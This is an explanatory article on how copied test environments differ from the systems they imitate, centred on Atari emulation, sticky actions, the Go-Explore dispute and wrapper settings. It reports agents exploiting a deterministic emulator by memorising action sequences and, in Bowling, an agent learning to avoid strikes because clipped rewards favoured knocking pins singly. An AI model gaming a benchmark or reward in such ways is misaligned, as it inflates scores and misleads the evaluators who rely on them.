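# Fidelity gaps between copied test environments and the originals in AI agent evaluation

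## What a copied environment is and where it can differ

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action until its task ends. People who want to know how well an agent plays a console game, tidies an inbox or books a room usually test it on a copy of the real system, such as an emulated console, a mail server full of invented messages or a look-alike website. The copy stands in for the original, which is the system whose behaviour the test should represent. A fidelity gap is a difference in behaviour between the two that an agent could encounter during a task. Some gaps have no effect, while others raise or lower scores, change how agents rank, or reward behaviour that would fail in the original.

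### One task, step by step

*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) presents replicas of eleven consumer websites, including Staynb, which imitates Airbnb. In a sample task, the user wants to return to the last well-rated place they stayed at in London for 12 to 14 December, and to send the landlord a message mentioning the earlier visit. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a screenshot of the page, and picks an action, such as clicking a menu. The replica's code then runs and the browser moves to a new state. When the agent signals that it has finished, a program checks whether the changes in the browser's stored data match those the task requires. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.

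*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming interface that reduces this loop to two commands. "Reset" puts the environment in a starting state, and "step" carries out one action and returns the new observation and the reward. The interface is based on a standard mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a) that gives the probabilities of the next state, a reward function R(s, a, s′), a set of possible observations Ω, a function O(s) that turns a state into an observation, and a distribution μ over starting states. In the booking task, s is the complete state of the browser, and O(s) may be only a picture of one page.

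Software also needs a rule for ending an episode, which the mathematics leaves out, and the rule can change which behaviour is best. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race. If the finish line ends the episode permanently, the best driver may cross it on course for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If the episode instead runs out of time there, the learning algorithm counts the rewards that would have followed, so safer driving is better.

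### Why evaluators use copies

Speed is one reason to copy an environment. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, put simulation at 50 to 90 percent of training time. They translated Pokémon Showdown, a battle simulator that runs as a server for human players, into code for graphics processors. Throughput under random actions rose from 21,000 steps a second to 500 million. Much of that gain comes from running tens of thousands of battles at once, whereas the baseline server ran on a single thread.

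Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClawsBench* that an agent's mistakes in a live email or document account may be irreversible. On their stand-in services, the evaluator restores a saved database and starts again. *WebArena* (2023) emphasizes fair comparison. Live sites show agents CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep bots out, and their content changes without warning, so two agents tested months apart would not face the same site. Mistakes also cost less on a copy, since no one pays for a wrong booking, and a copy can produce rare events on demand. For example, Garg and colleagues can set their imitation of Uber to fail to find a driver.

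Several of these benefits come from the gaps. Garg and colleagues froze prices and dates, logged the agent in beforehand, and removed CAPTCHAs and bot detection. Each choice makes a run easier to start or repeat but removes something an agent would have to handle on the real site.

### Kinds of copy

An emulator imitates a machine's hardware and runs the original program on it. Stella does this for the Atari 2600 console. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes how agents reach Stella through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), an interface that passes joystick actions in and screens and rewards out. The game's rules stay the same because its original code is running. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites more than 45 Atari games for graphics processors, including their physics, collisions and scoring,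 so any quirk of the original code that the programmers missed is absent from the copy.

Either sort of environment usually has a wrapper, which is code between the agent and the environment that changes observations, actions, rewards or episode endings. The Farama Foundation's *Wrappers* page gives the example of a simulated hopping robot whose motor commands run from −1 to 1. The wrapper lets the agent send numbers from 0 to 1 and converts them to the robot's range. This causes a problem only if someone runs the policy (the rule, usually a trained network, by which an agent picks its next action) without the wrapper, because the robot then never receives a negative command.

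The usual copies of online software are mock services and clones. A mock service accepts the same API calls as the real service but keeps its own data. The mock Gmail in ClawsBench accepts requests in Google's format and stores its messages in a small database, and the grader compares that database before and after the task. A clone, such as Staynb, imitates the pages a person would see.

A container is an isolated package of files, programs and settings that stands in for a working computer. *TerminalWorld* (2026) starts from recordings of people typing commands. A language-model agent works out which software each recording needed, builds a container and replays a reference script in it. The agent repairs the container until the script finishes without reporting an error. This produced containers for 5,035 tasks. The replay tests only one way of doing each task, so an agent that tries another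 may find a program or file missing.

The categories overlap. Karten and colleagues also rewrote PyBoy, an emulator of the Game Boy, in a faster language and checked the result against PyBoy. A perfect translation would reproduce any differences between PyBoy and the Game Boy.

### Where the gaps sit

Whatever the kind of copy, a gap can sit in any of these parts:

- Dynamics, meaning which state follows from an action. The Pokémon translation covers 1,370 move effects, and an error in any of them changes some battles. A setting can also alter the dynamics from outside the game, as sticky actions do when they repeat the agent's previous action at random.
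- Observations. Atari agents normally receive one image for every four frames, and that image merges the last two of the four. A human player receives all of them.
- Permitted actions. Players of Breakout turned a paddle that moved continuously. Castro notes that the ALE reduces it to three discrete options.
- Timing. Garg and colleagues add a simulated network delay, two seconds by default. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates office-type tasks, stops each one after 300 seconds unless the evaluator sets another limit.
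- Stored data, such as the listings, messages and past bookings that the agent finds.
- Scoring. Many Atari set-ups clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that a gain of 1,000 points looks to the learning agent like a gain of 1. A booking site has no reward at all, and there the whole scoring rule is the evaluator's invention.
- Computing resources. *SkillsBench* (2026) gives its containers one to four processor cores and 2 to 10 gigabytes of memory, depending on the task, and no graphics processor.

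A copy can be harder for an agent to work in than the original, as well as easier. The mock services in ClawEnvKit disrupt a quarter of the requests that send data, with either an error (too many requests or a server fault) or a delay of two to four seconds. These rates are meant to test how an agent recovers from disruptions and do not estimate how often any particular service fails.

### Three standards of sameness

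Karten and colleagues state the strictest standard. Start both environments from the same random seed and feed both the same sequence of actions. At every step t the observations, rewards and end-of-episode signals must match:

oₜ = o′ₜ, rₜ = r′ₜ, dₜ = d′ₜ

This must hold for every seed and every action sequence, which nobody can check in full. The Atari has 18 joystick actions, so there are 18¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹²⁵, possible sequences of 100 steps. Testers therefore check a sample, and Karten and colleagues ran 100 episodes per environment. The standard also requires an original that accepts a seed, and a live website doesn't accept one.

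For simulated physics, where numbers are continuous, they relax equality to a tolerance ε. If xₜ collects the numbers that the environment returns at step t, then the largest difference in any single component must stay small:

maxᵢ |xₜ,ᵢ − x′ₜ,ᵢ| ≤ ε

For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they set ε at 0.001.

In *stable-envs-v1*, BuGhanem, Capuano and colleagues (2026) ported a library of simulated control tasks to graphics processors. For four of the tasks, they ran the original and the port from the same starting state with the same 20 actions. The largest error was zero in three tasks and 4 × 10⁻¹³ in the fourth. They also drew the same states in both versions and compared the images. On the graphics processor, the mean squared error, with pixel values from 0 to 255, was almost zero for three tasks and 2.16 for Reacher. They call the Reacher figure negligible, and it probably is,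 but an average doesn't show where the error lies. In a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, 2.16 could mean that every pixel is off by about 1.5 levels, or that some forty pixels, perhaps at the edge of the arm, are off by 50. Twenty actions is also a short run for physics with collisions, in which small errors can grow.

BuGhanem and colleagues then trained and tested the same kind of model entirely in the source and, separately, entirely in the port. Success rates in the source ranged from 74 percent in Cube, a robot arm task, to 94 percent in PushT. Rates in the port were lower by 0.7 percentage points in TwoRoom, PushT and Reacher and by 2.7 in Cube. Cube's measured state error was zero and its image error on the graphics processor was close to zero, so training noise looks like a better explanation for its larger drop than a fidelity gap. The results are averages over three evaluation seeds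 with no spread reported, which makes it hard to draw a firmer conclusion.

That last comparison belongs to a weaker standard, learning parity, under which agents should learn at similar speed and reach similar scores in copy and original. Delfosse and colleagues chose this standard because reproducing the Atari's circuits cycle by cycle would have slowed the games on graphics processors and made their rules hard to edit. They also regard trained policies as too brittle to carry over between independently written simulators. Under their criterion, games that agents master quickly in the ALE, such as Pong, should also be quick to master in the rewrite, and hard ones, such as Montezuma's Revenge, should stay hard. They trained one common algorithm on 15 games, with three runs each, and found learning curves of comparable shape and final scores in the same order of magnitude. This criterion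 is loose enough to accept a game in which agents reach 200 points in one version and 900 in the other. A score from the rewrite therefore can't be treated as equivalent to an ALE score, and Delfosse and colleagues do not offer the rewrite as a drop-in replacement.

None of the three standards directly measures whether the copy ranks agents in the same order as the original. If a copy lowers every agent's score by ten points, it mismeasures absolute ability but still ranks the agents correctly. But two agents can swap places in a copy that is right on average if one of them depends on the part that differs. This is most likely when scores are close. In ClawsBench, the five best models, all running in the same agent software, completed between 53 and 63 percent of tasks, so a fidelity gap that lowered one model's score by a few points could change their order. Rank correlation, a number from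 −1 to 1, measures how far two tests agree on the order. Calculating it for a given copy requires running the same agents in both the copy and the original.

### The purpose decides which gaps matter

Whether a gap is a defect depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, contrast BrowseComp, in which agents search the live web, with BrowseComp-Plus, which supplies a fixed collection of documents. The fixed collection is better for comparing two language models, because both search the same material. Testing whether a complete agent copes with the web as it changes requires the live version, or several snapshots from different dates.

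Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, take the point further. They define a simulator as software that implements an environment's dynamics and in which actions have no real consequences. An engineer with a simulated wastewater plant may want the best controller for that simulation. This is solving the simulator, and any trick that finds the controller is fair. A researcher may instead use a simulator as a proxy for learning in deployment, where the agent has one environment, cannot control its dynamics and pays for its mistakes. The two uses permit different things:

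| | Simulator as a proxy | Solving a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Environments per agent | One | Any number |
| Jumping to a chosen state | No | Yes |
| Trying several outcomes from one state and action | No | Yes |
| Suitable methods | Learning from a single stream of experience; planning with a learned model | The same, plus parallel copies, planning with the simulator itself, parallel tuning and resets that aid exploration |
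| Measure of success | Average return during learning; amount of experience needed | Return of the best policy found; total computation |

Vandergrift and colleagues' experiment with PQN shows what happens when a researcher mixes the columns. PQN is a learning algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, up to 1,024 in its published form. They trained it on a miniature version of the Atari game Asterix in three configurations, with 30 random seeds for each. The first used the default 128 environments. The second used one environment and changed nothing else. The third also used one environment but collected 4,096 steps before each update, so that every update drew on as much experience as in the default. PQN learned much more slowly with a single environment. Changing only the number of environments also lowered its performance, and restoring it required the longer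 collection period.

Part of the slowdown is arithmetic, since the graph counts one step in all 128 copies as a single step. But a practitioner would face that part of the slowdown too, because nobody has 128 identical factories to learn in. The rules of Asterix were the same in all three configurations, so even a copy with perfect dynamics can mislead if it allows the agent something that the original forbids.

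Vandergrift and colleagues use Dreamer, an agent that learned to play Minecraft, to counter the objection that readers can tell from context which use applies in a paper. Dreamer built its own model of the game although it could have planned with the game itself, which suggests that Minecraft was a proxy. But it also trained on 64 copies at once, which suggests that Minecraft wasn't.

Their argument concerns agents that learn as they go. A language model with fixed weights does not, but its evaluator can still restore a copied environment and rerun a task, which users cannot do in the original. Li and colleagues ran each office task five times from the same saved state. The average over those runs, rather than the best of them, estimates how often a user would get a good result from a single try, because a user cannot restore a real mailbox after a bad run.

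## Deterministic emulation and sticky actions in Atari

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) keeps the original rules of Atari games, so the fidelity gap comes from how the games are run. Each game always starts from the same state, nothing random happens afterwards, and no human player varies the timing of the moves. An agent can therefore score well by finding one good sequence of joystick moves and replaying it.

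### How the ALE runs a game

The Atari 2600 draws 60 frames a second. For each frame, the ALE passes the Stella emulator one of 18 actions. There are 18 because the joystick has three positions on each of two axes and a fire button that is either pressed or not (*CALE*, 2024). Stella computes the next frame, and the ALE returns the screen or the contents of the console's 128 bytes of memory, along with the change in score and whether the game is over. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) reports a top speed of 6,000 frames a second, 100 times as fast as the console.

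The ALE also has two commands that a person playing on a console lacks. One saves the current game's full state, including its memory, registers and address counters, and the other restores a saved state.

The emulated games are deterministic, meaning that each state s and action a lead to a single next state s′, so p(s′ | s, a) = 1 (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2018). The starting state is also fixed. In some games, a reset can leave different values in the timers, registers and memory, but the ALE removes this variation. The sequence of actions therefore determines everything that happens in an episode.

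Deterministic emulation is faithful to the Atari 2600 hardware, which had no source of randomness either. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how programmers worked around this. A typical game used a seed stored in the cartridge to generate a long, fixed series of random-looking numbers. The program drew a number from the series at every frame, even during the title screen. People take varying amounts of time to press start, so each game began at a different point in the series. Other games used the player's own moves as a source of variation. The emulator reproduces the generator, but no person is there to vary the delay before the game starts.

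Deterministic emulation allows an agent to use an open-loop policy, which plays a fixed list of actions regardless of what is on the screen. A closed-loop policy chooses each action based on the screen. Farama's *Environments*, the ALE's current documentation, still warns that agents can reach state-of-the-art scores by memorising a sequence of actions.

### The Brute

The Brute is an algorithm designed to exploit these properties. It keeps a tree in which every node is a history, that is, the full list of actions and observations since the start of the game:

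hₜ = a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, oₜ

For each history h and action a, it stores a value q̂(h, a), which is −∞ until it has tried a after h.

1. In the first episode, all the values are tied at −∞. The Brute breaks ties at random, so it plays randomly until the game ends.
2. It then works back from the last node to the first and updates the value of each action it took: q̂(h, a) = r(h, a) + γ max_b q̂(h′, b). Here r is the reward, h′ is the history that followed, and b ranges over the actions available there. Machado and colleagues set γ to 1, so the value is simply the number of points the Brute can still collect along the best continuation it knows.
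3. In the next episode, it takes the highest-valued action at each node, which means replaying its best game so far. Occasionally it takes a random action instead.
4. A random action usually leads to a history it has never seen, where every value is again −∞. It plays randomly from there to the end and repeats the update. If the new ending earned more points than the old one, the maximum in the formula carries the higher value back up the tree, and later episodes follow the new branch.

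The probability of a random action in the experiments was 0.005/log(n + 2), where n is the number of earlier visits to the node. With natural logarithms, this is about 1 in 140 at a new node and 1 in 1,400 after a thousand visits. As visits to the early nodes accumulate, the search gradually varies the opening of the game less and explores later stages more.

Step 2 of the method relies on determinism. Trying an action once shows exactly what it does, so the Brute can reproduce a good result by repeating the same moves. Each value is a lower bound on what perfect play could earn from that point. The screens in the histories add no information, because the actions already determine them.

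Machado and colleagues report that an earlier study, which used a different evaluation protocol, found that the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

### The sticky-action rule

Machado and colleagues' remedy was sticky actions. If the agent chooses action a at frame t, the action that the emulator executes is:

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς

Aₜ = the action executed at frame t − 1, with probability ς

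The standard stickiness, ς, is 0.25. The draw at each frame is independent, so the probability that a new action is delayed by exactly k frames is ςᵏ(1 − ς). The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds.

The rule has no effect while the agent keeps choosing the same action, because the previous action and the new one are then identical. Only changes of action are at risk. Suppose a memorised sequence contains 20 changes that must each happen on an exact frame. The probability that all of them happen on time is

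0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.0032

or about 0.3 percent, one attempt in 315.

How much this lowers the success rate depends on how exact the timing has to be. If the game tolerated a delay of one frame at each change, the chance of making any one change in time would be 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375, and the whole sequence would work 28 percent of the time. With a tolerance of two frames, it would work 73 percent of the time. These figures assume that a late move doesn't affect the rest of the game. In games that generate random numbers from the player's moves, a delay of one frame can change what the enemies do next, and the rest of the memorised sequence then no longer fits the game.

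Most agents do not choose a new action at every frame. With a frame skip of four, the agent chooses once and the ALE applies the choice for four frames. The sticky rule still operates on each frame separately, until the new action gets through. From then on it is also the previous action, and nothing more can go wrong until the agent changes its mind. The possible outcomes of one change of action are:

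| Frames with the old action | Frames with the new action | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 18.75% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.69% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.17% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39% |

The agent completely loses only one in 256 changes of action. If the rule applied once per decision instead of once per frame, it would be much harsher, since a quarter of all changes would be lost for four frames. Even with the per-frame rule, the chance that 20 changes all start on time is 0.3 percent, because each one must get through on its first frame.

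Sticky actions also differ from a random delay because the agent can cancel a move. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. With sticky actions, an agent can switch to "do nothing" before it lands on an edge square, and the old jump command will probably have stopped repeating by then. A random delay would keep the jump command active until the delay ran out, whatever the agent did.

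### Scores with and without sticky actions

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning agents. Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features is a linear method that uses hand-designed descriptions of where coloured blobs sit on the screen, and DQN is a neural network that learns from the screen images. Each agent played 50 million frames per game with a frame skip of five, and the scores below are averages over its last 100 episodes. The Brute and the linear method had 24 trials each, and DQN had five.

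| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Linear, deterministic | Linear, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

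In the deterministic games, the Brute came first of the three agents in Asterix and Space Invaders and last in the other three games. It barely scored in Freeway, which shows that determinism doesn't help until the search has found a good sequence to repeat. With sticky actions, it came last in all five games, including the two where it had come first, and its score fell by 96 percent in Asterix and 90 percent in Space Invaders.

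Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That is fair for DQN, whose largest proportional loss was 11 percent, in Asterix, but a bit generous for the linear method, which lost between 10 and 19 percent in every game except Freeway. The linear method's loss in Space Invaders is more than seven times its standard error, so it isn't noise, and it was enough for DQN to overtake the linear method in that game. One of their design goals was that sticky actions should not hinder agents that don't rely on determinism. On these figures, sticky actions met that goal only approximately, unless the linear method relied on determinism to some extent.

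*Dopamine* (2018) also finds that sticky actions usually lower the scores of both DQN and its stronger successor, Rainbow, though Rainbow seemed to improve in Space Invaders. Rainbow outscored DQN with or without sticky actions. *First return then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) goes further than Machado and colleagues, citing evidence that scores can fall substantially when sticky actions replace random starts.

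An agent may score lower under sticky actions because it was relying on memorised timing, or because it was reacting properly but the game became harder when some of its moves came late. The score alone isn't enough to tell which. Retraining the agent with sticky actions helps to separate the two causes, since an agent that can react has the chance to adapt.

### Other ways to add randomness

Sticky actions came after several other remedies, and Machado and colleagues go through the strengths and weaknesses of each.

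Random no-op starts are the mildest way to add randomness. The agent does nothing for a random number of steps, commonly up to 30, and the game is deterministic after that. With only 31 possible starts, a memorising agent needs at most 31 sequences and a way to identify the right one from the screen. The Brute's tree already distinguishes the starts, because its histories include observations. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under no-op starts, and that the no-ops have no effect in Freeway.

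Human starts begin each episode from a position taken from a person's game. The positions vary much more, but the game is still deterministic after that. Someone also has to choose the positions, and scores from different positions are not comparable. For example, an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not when it starts near the end.

Random frame skips hold each action for a varying number of frames, which was two, three or four in some older settings. This disturbs timing throughout the episode, but an agent can't react to anything that happens while its action is running. Its new action also always takes effect immediately, and Machado and colleagues count this perfect reaction time as a drawback.

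With a small probability, the random actions method replaces the agent's chosen action with a random legal one. This breaks memorised sequences, but it can also kill an agent that is playing well, for example by making it hop off the edge of the pyramid in Q*bert.

| Remedy | Random after the start? | Main cost to an agent that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | No | Unfamiliar starting states |
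| Human starts | No | Starting states far from normal play |
| Random frame skips | Yes | Cannot respond while an action is running |
| Random actions | Yes | Occasional moves it would never choose |
| Sticky actions | Yes | Some changes of action come late |

Hausknecht and Stone tested no-op starts, random actions and repeated actions. Their "epsilon-repeat" is the same idea as sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues made the standard three years later. They used two agents produced by an evolutionary algorithm. Memorizing-NEAT had evolved on fully deterministic games and was known to memorise sequences. Randomized-NEAT had evolved on the same games with random actions on 0.5 percent of frames, and it scored lower in deterministic games but coped better with disturbance. An ideal remedy for determinism would ruin memorizing-NEAT's scores without affecting randomized-NEAT's.

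They ran both agents on 61 games and put the scores on a common scale:

- No-op starts, with a delay of between 0 and 499 frames, changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero in both cases. But they also did considerable damage to the randomised agent, and Hausknecht and Stone suspected that the method was too harsh. A delay of 499 frames is more than eight seconds, much longer than the later convention.
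- Random actions drastically reduced the memorising agent's scores at a rate of only 0.5 percent. At that rate a random move comes about once every 200 frames, or every 3.3 seconds of play.
- Repeated actions were just as effective against the memorising agent and had very little effect on the randomised one.

Hausknecht and Stone therefore preferred repeated actions. Their experiment is limited, however, because each result is a single evaluation per game, and the randomised agent had evolved with random actions, so it had some practice with similar disturbances. An agent that reacts to the screen but has only played deterministic games might do worse. They also left open whether the environment should signal to the agent that it has overridden an action. They thought two-player games might be the best long-term answer, because the randomness would come from the opponent.

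The ALE now applies sticky actions by default, following Machado and colleagues' argument for them. Other projects use different repeat probabilities. MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari-like games, repeats the last action with probability 0.1, according to *$\beta$-DQN* (2025). At that rate, 20 timed changes of action all succeed about 12 percent of the time, about forty times as often as at 0.25. Sticky actions randomise only the player's actions. *STORI* (2025) modified Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and BankHeist so that experimenters can control several types of randomness in the environment.

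### The Go-Explore dispute

In November 2018, researchers at Uber announced results that started a public argument about which remedy to use. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, rewards are so rare that ordinary learning agents hardly ever find one. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported an average of 469,209 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best was 11,347. On Pitfall, where the researchers knew of no earlier algorithm that had scored above zero, Go-Explore averaged over 21,000.

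Go-Explore works in two phases. In the first, it keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached, each with the sequence of actions that led there. It picks a situation, returns to it, takes random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. Because the emulator was deterministic, Go-Explore could have returned to a situation by replaying the actions, but it loaded a saved emulator state instead, which solved the first level 45 times faster. The resulting sequences are brittle, so in the second phase a neural network learns to imitate them from varied starting positions, producing a policy that plays from the screen. The highest-scoring versions also used some knowledge of the game, such as the character's position and the number of keys it held.

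Lehman and colleagues tested the final networks with up to 30 random no-ops, which they took to be the standard, and without sticky actions. They later wrote that they hadn't known the convention had changed.

Two objections followed. The first was that the test used random no-ops, which leave the game deterministic once it begins. The networks might therefore still have depended on exact timing, and earlier results obtained with sticky actions were not directly comparable. The second concerned training. In The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* (2018), Julian Togelius, who works on AI for games, said that Go-Explore "throws the whole RL problem overboard" and simply searches, exploiting a deterministic game that it can reset. Rupam Mahmood of the robotics company Kindred AI said more broadly that simulators often assume that the world is deterministic and stands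 still while the agent computes, and that such differences from the real world had made learning on physical robots difficult.

The objection about the test was something the researchers could check, and they did so within about two weeks. They first ran the existing networks with sticky actions and then trained new ones with sticky actions in the second phase. The average scores were:

| Networks and test | Montezuma's Revenge, no game knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge, with game knowledge | Pitfall, with game knowledge |
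|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks, no-op starts | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| Original networks, sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Networks trained with sticky actions, sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |

The middle row supports the critics. Networks that coped with random starts lost 45 percent of their score in one case and 85 percent in another when the timing varied during play, so the no-op test had not shown that they were robust. Their scores still beat the earlier records. The bottom row supports Lehman and colleagues. After retraining, the network without game knowledge recovered almost everything, which suggests that most of its loss came from a lack of practice with late moves and little from the game being harder. The network with game knowledge recovered less, but Lehman and colleagues thought that further training could raise the scores a little.

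The objection about training was a disagreement over the benchmark's purpose. Lehman and colleagues argued that most applications of reinforcement learning would train in simulators anyway, and that nobody should mind how a rescue robot learned its job so long as it copes with randomness when deployed. They accepted that some agents must learn directly in the real world, and proposed separate benchmarks, one with randomness only in testing and one with randomness in training as well. They claimed no record on the second kind because they hadn't tested Go-Explore there, and credited the best result to another algorithm, Random Network Distillation. Vandergrift and colleagues later drew the same distinction between solving a simulator and using one as a proxy.

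Ecoffet and colleagues, a team that included the original three researchers, responded to both objections in 2020. They used sticky actions in all their tests and excluded earlier results obtained only with no-ops from their comparison. Without game knowledge, the new version averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with a previous best of 11,618. With game knowledge, it averaged 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

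Another version of Go-Explore never restores a saved state. It trains a policy to return to a chosen situation by playing, which lets it handle randomness throughout training. With game knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, still ahead of earlier algorithms and average human play, so Go-Explore's approach does not depend on resets. But the version that used resets scored about 18 times as much on Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much on Pitfall. The benefit of resets may be smaller than this gap, because the scores of the version without them were still rising when training ended. Even so, reloading saved games, which an agent on a real console could not do, seems to have raised scores a great deal.

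### Sticky actions and human play

Sticky actions arguably repair a flaw in the copy. People do not press buttons on exact frames, so an agent that does has an ability that no player of the original had. Farama's *Environment Specifications* reports that 0.25 was the highest setting at which human play-testers noticed no delay in the controls, so to a person the modified game feels the same as the unmodified one.

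That test shows that the setting does not bother people, but not that the agent plays under human conditions. The average delay is 6 milliseconds, while human reaction time is roughly 200 milliseconds. The agent still receives its observation without delay, and the game still waits for it to choose. Without a frame skip, it can change its action up to 60 times a second, which according to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) leads to "inhumanly jittery play" in most games. A frame skip of four reduces this to 15 decisions a second and probably does more than sticky actions to make the play look human. The randomness is also artificial. A working joystick does not repeat the last command a quarter of the time, and human timing errors can be early as well as late, whereas sticky actions can only delay a command.

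No-op starts imitate the console more closely than sticky actions do, because they mimic the pause at the title screen that many Atari games used to generate random numbers. But they are the weaker test, as the Brute and the first Go-Explore networks showed. A complete imitation would need both that pause and a realistic model of a player's hands, or an agent that works a physical joystick.

Farama's more modest reason for the rule is to separate research on finding good action sequences from research on controllers that cope with disturbance. Sticky actions do this well. They are best understood as a robustness test added to the copy. A high score under them is evidence that an agent responds to the current state of the game, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform with human limits on perception and movement.

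## Wrappers, settings and version numbers

Sticky actions are one of several settings that make the Atari game an agent plays differ from the game on the cartridge. Others shrink the picture, change the rewards, remove buttons or end the game early. Researchers often keep their library's defaults, which differ between libraries and have changed over the years, so two agents that both play "Breakout" may face different tasks.

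### One frame on its way to the agent

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The ALE produces each frame as 210 rows of 160 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 100,800 numbers. Most agents since DQN have received something quite different, after five steps whose order varies:

1. Frame skip. The wrapper holds the agent's action for four frames and passes on one image. Machado and colleagues point out that this makes the learning problem simpler, which can raise scores. The cost is that the agent cannot make a move that lasts a single frame.
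2. Maximum over two frames. For each pixel, the wrapper keeps the larger of the values in the last two frames.
3. Greyscale. One brightness value replaces the three colour values, which leaves 33,600 numbers. This can lower a score where two objects differ in colour but not in brightness.
4. Resizing. The picture shrinks to 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers. Its height falls by a factor of 2.5 and its width by 1.9, so small objects such as the ball can blur.
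5. Stacking. The agent receives the four latest images together. A single image shows where the ball is, and a stack also shows which way it is moving. The stack covers 16 frames, about a quarter of a second. A player remembers what happened before that, but an agent without a memory of its own does not.

Taking each pixel's maximum over two frames brings the copy closer to the original. Atari programmers could draw an object only in every other frame because the phosphor in a 1970s television glowed long enough to bridge the gap. The emulator has no phosphor, so an agent that saw only every fourth frame might never see such an object. Four is an even number, so the object could be absent from every frame the agent saw.

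The ALE can also remove flicker by averaging the colours of two frames, and the default for this setting has changed three times. According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*, early versions averaged colours by default, version 0.5.0 turned this off in June 2015, version 0.5.1 turned it back on that October, and version 0.6.0 turned it off again in December 2017.

Even "84 by 84 greyscale" does not fully specify an image. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, resized their frames with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. EnvPool, a library that runs many environments at once, uses a different method by default. Toromanoff and colleagues also had to use a different image library for some runs because a supercomputer lacked the usual one, which made the resized images slightly different.

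### Rewards, lives and buttons

Reward clipping affects what an agent tries to do. Researchers clip rewards so that the same learning settings work in games with very different scoring, but they still publish scores in the game's own unclipped points.

In the Atari game Bowling, reward clipping can favor poor play. A perfect game earns a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, while knocking pins down one by one earns several rewards of 1. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent therefore learned to avoid strikes and spares. Its score stayed at about 30 between 10 million and 200 million training frames. Random play scores 23, and the usual human baseline is 161.

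Many researchers also end a training episode when the agent loses a life, although they let test games run to the end. A player on the console would carry on with the next life. Ending episodes early can teach an agent to avoid dying, but Machado and colleagues cite evidence that it can also reduce performance. They recommend ending an episode only when the game ends, partly because the life counter gives the agent information specific to each game.

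The reduced action set also gives the agent information about the game. Breakout's has four actions (do nothing, fire, right and left) instead of the full 18, so the agent doesn't have to learn which buttons matter.

In Breakout the player must also press fire to serve each ball, and until then nothing moves, there is no reward and the episode cannot end. Farama lists eight games that need a press to start, six of which need another after each lost life. EnvPool presses fire at the start by default. Without an automatic press, agents can get stuck and fill their training data with useless frames. Nine of the 18 actions in the full set include fire, and any of them serves the ball, so an agent pressing buttons at random serves with probability 1/2 at each decision, compared with 1/4 for the reduced set. Toromanoff and colleagues think that the full set probably makes the right button harder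 to learn, but these probabilities make that doubtful for Breakout, at least for an agent pressing buttons at random.

These aids rely on data about each game, and some of the data was wrong. The Farama Foundation corrected Pong's reduced action set and the end of the game in Q*bert in 2017, the detection of lives in Gravitar in 2019, and the end-of-game signal in Chopper Command in 2022. Toromanoff and colleagues mention that Breakout's reduced action set differed between versions, which interfered with reproducing a published score.

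### What v0, v4 and v5 mean

OpenAI's Gym library and its successor Gymnasium give each combination of settings a name. For Breakout, the names mean the following:

| Name | Sticky-action probability | Frame skip |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout-v0 | 0.25 | 2, 3 or 4, at random |
| BreakoutDeterministic-v0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| BreakoutNoFrameskip-v0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Breakout-v4 | 0 | 2, 3 or 4, at random |
| BreakoutDeterministic-v4 | 0 | 4 |
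| BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 | 0 | 1 |
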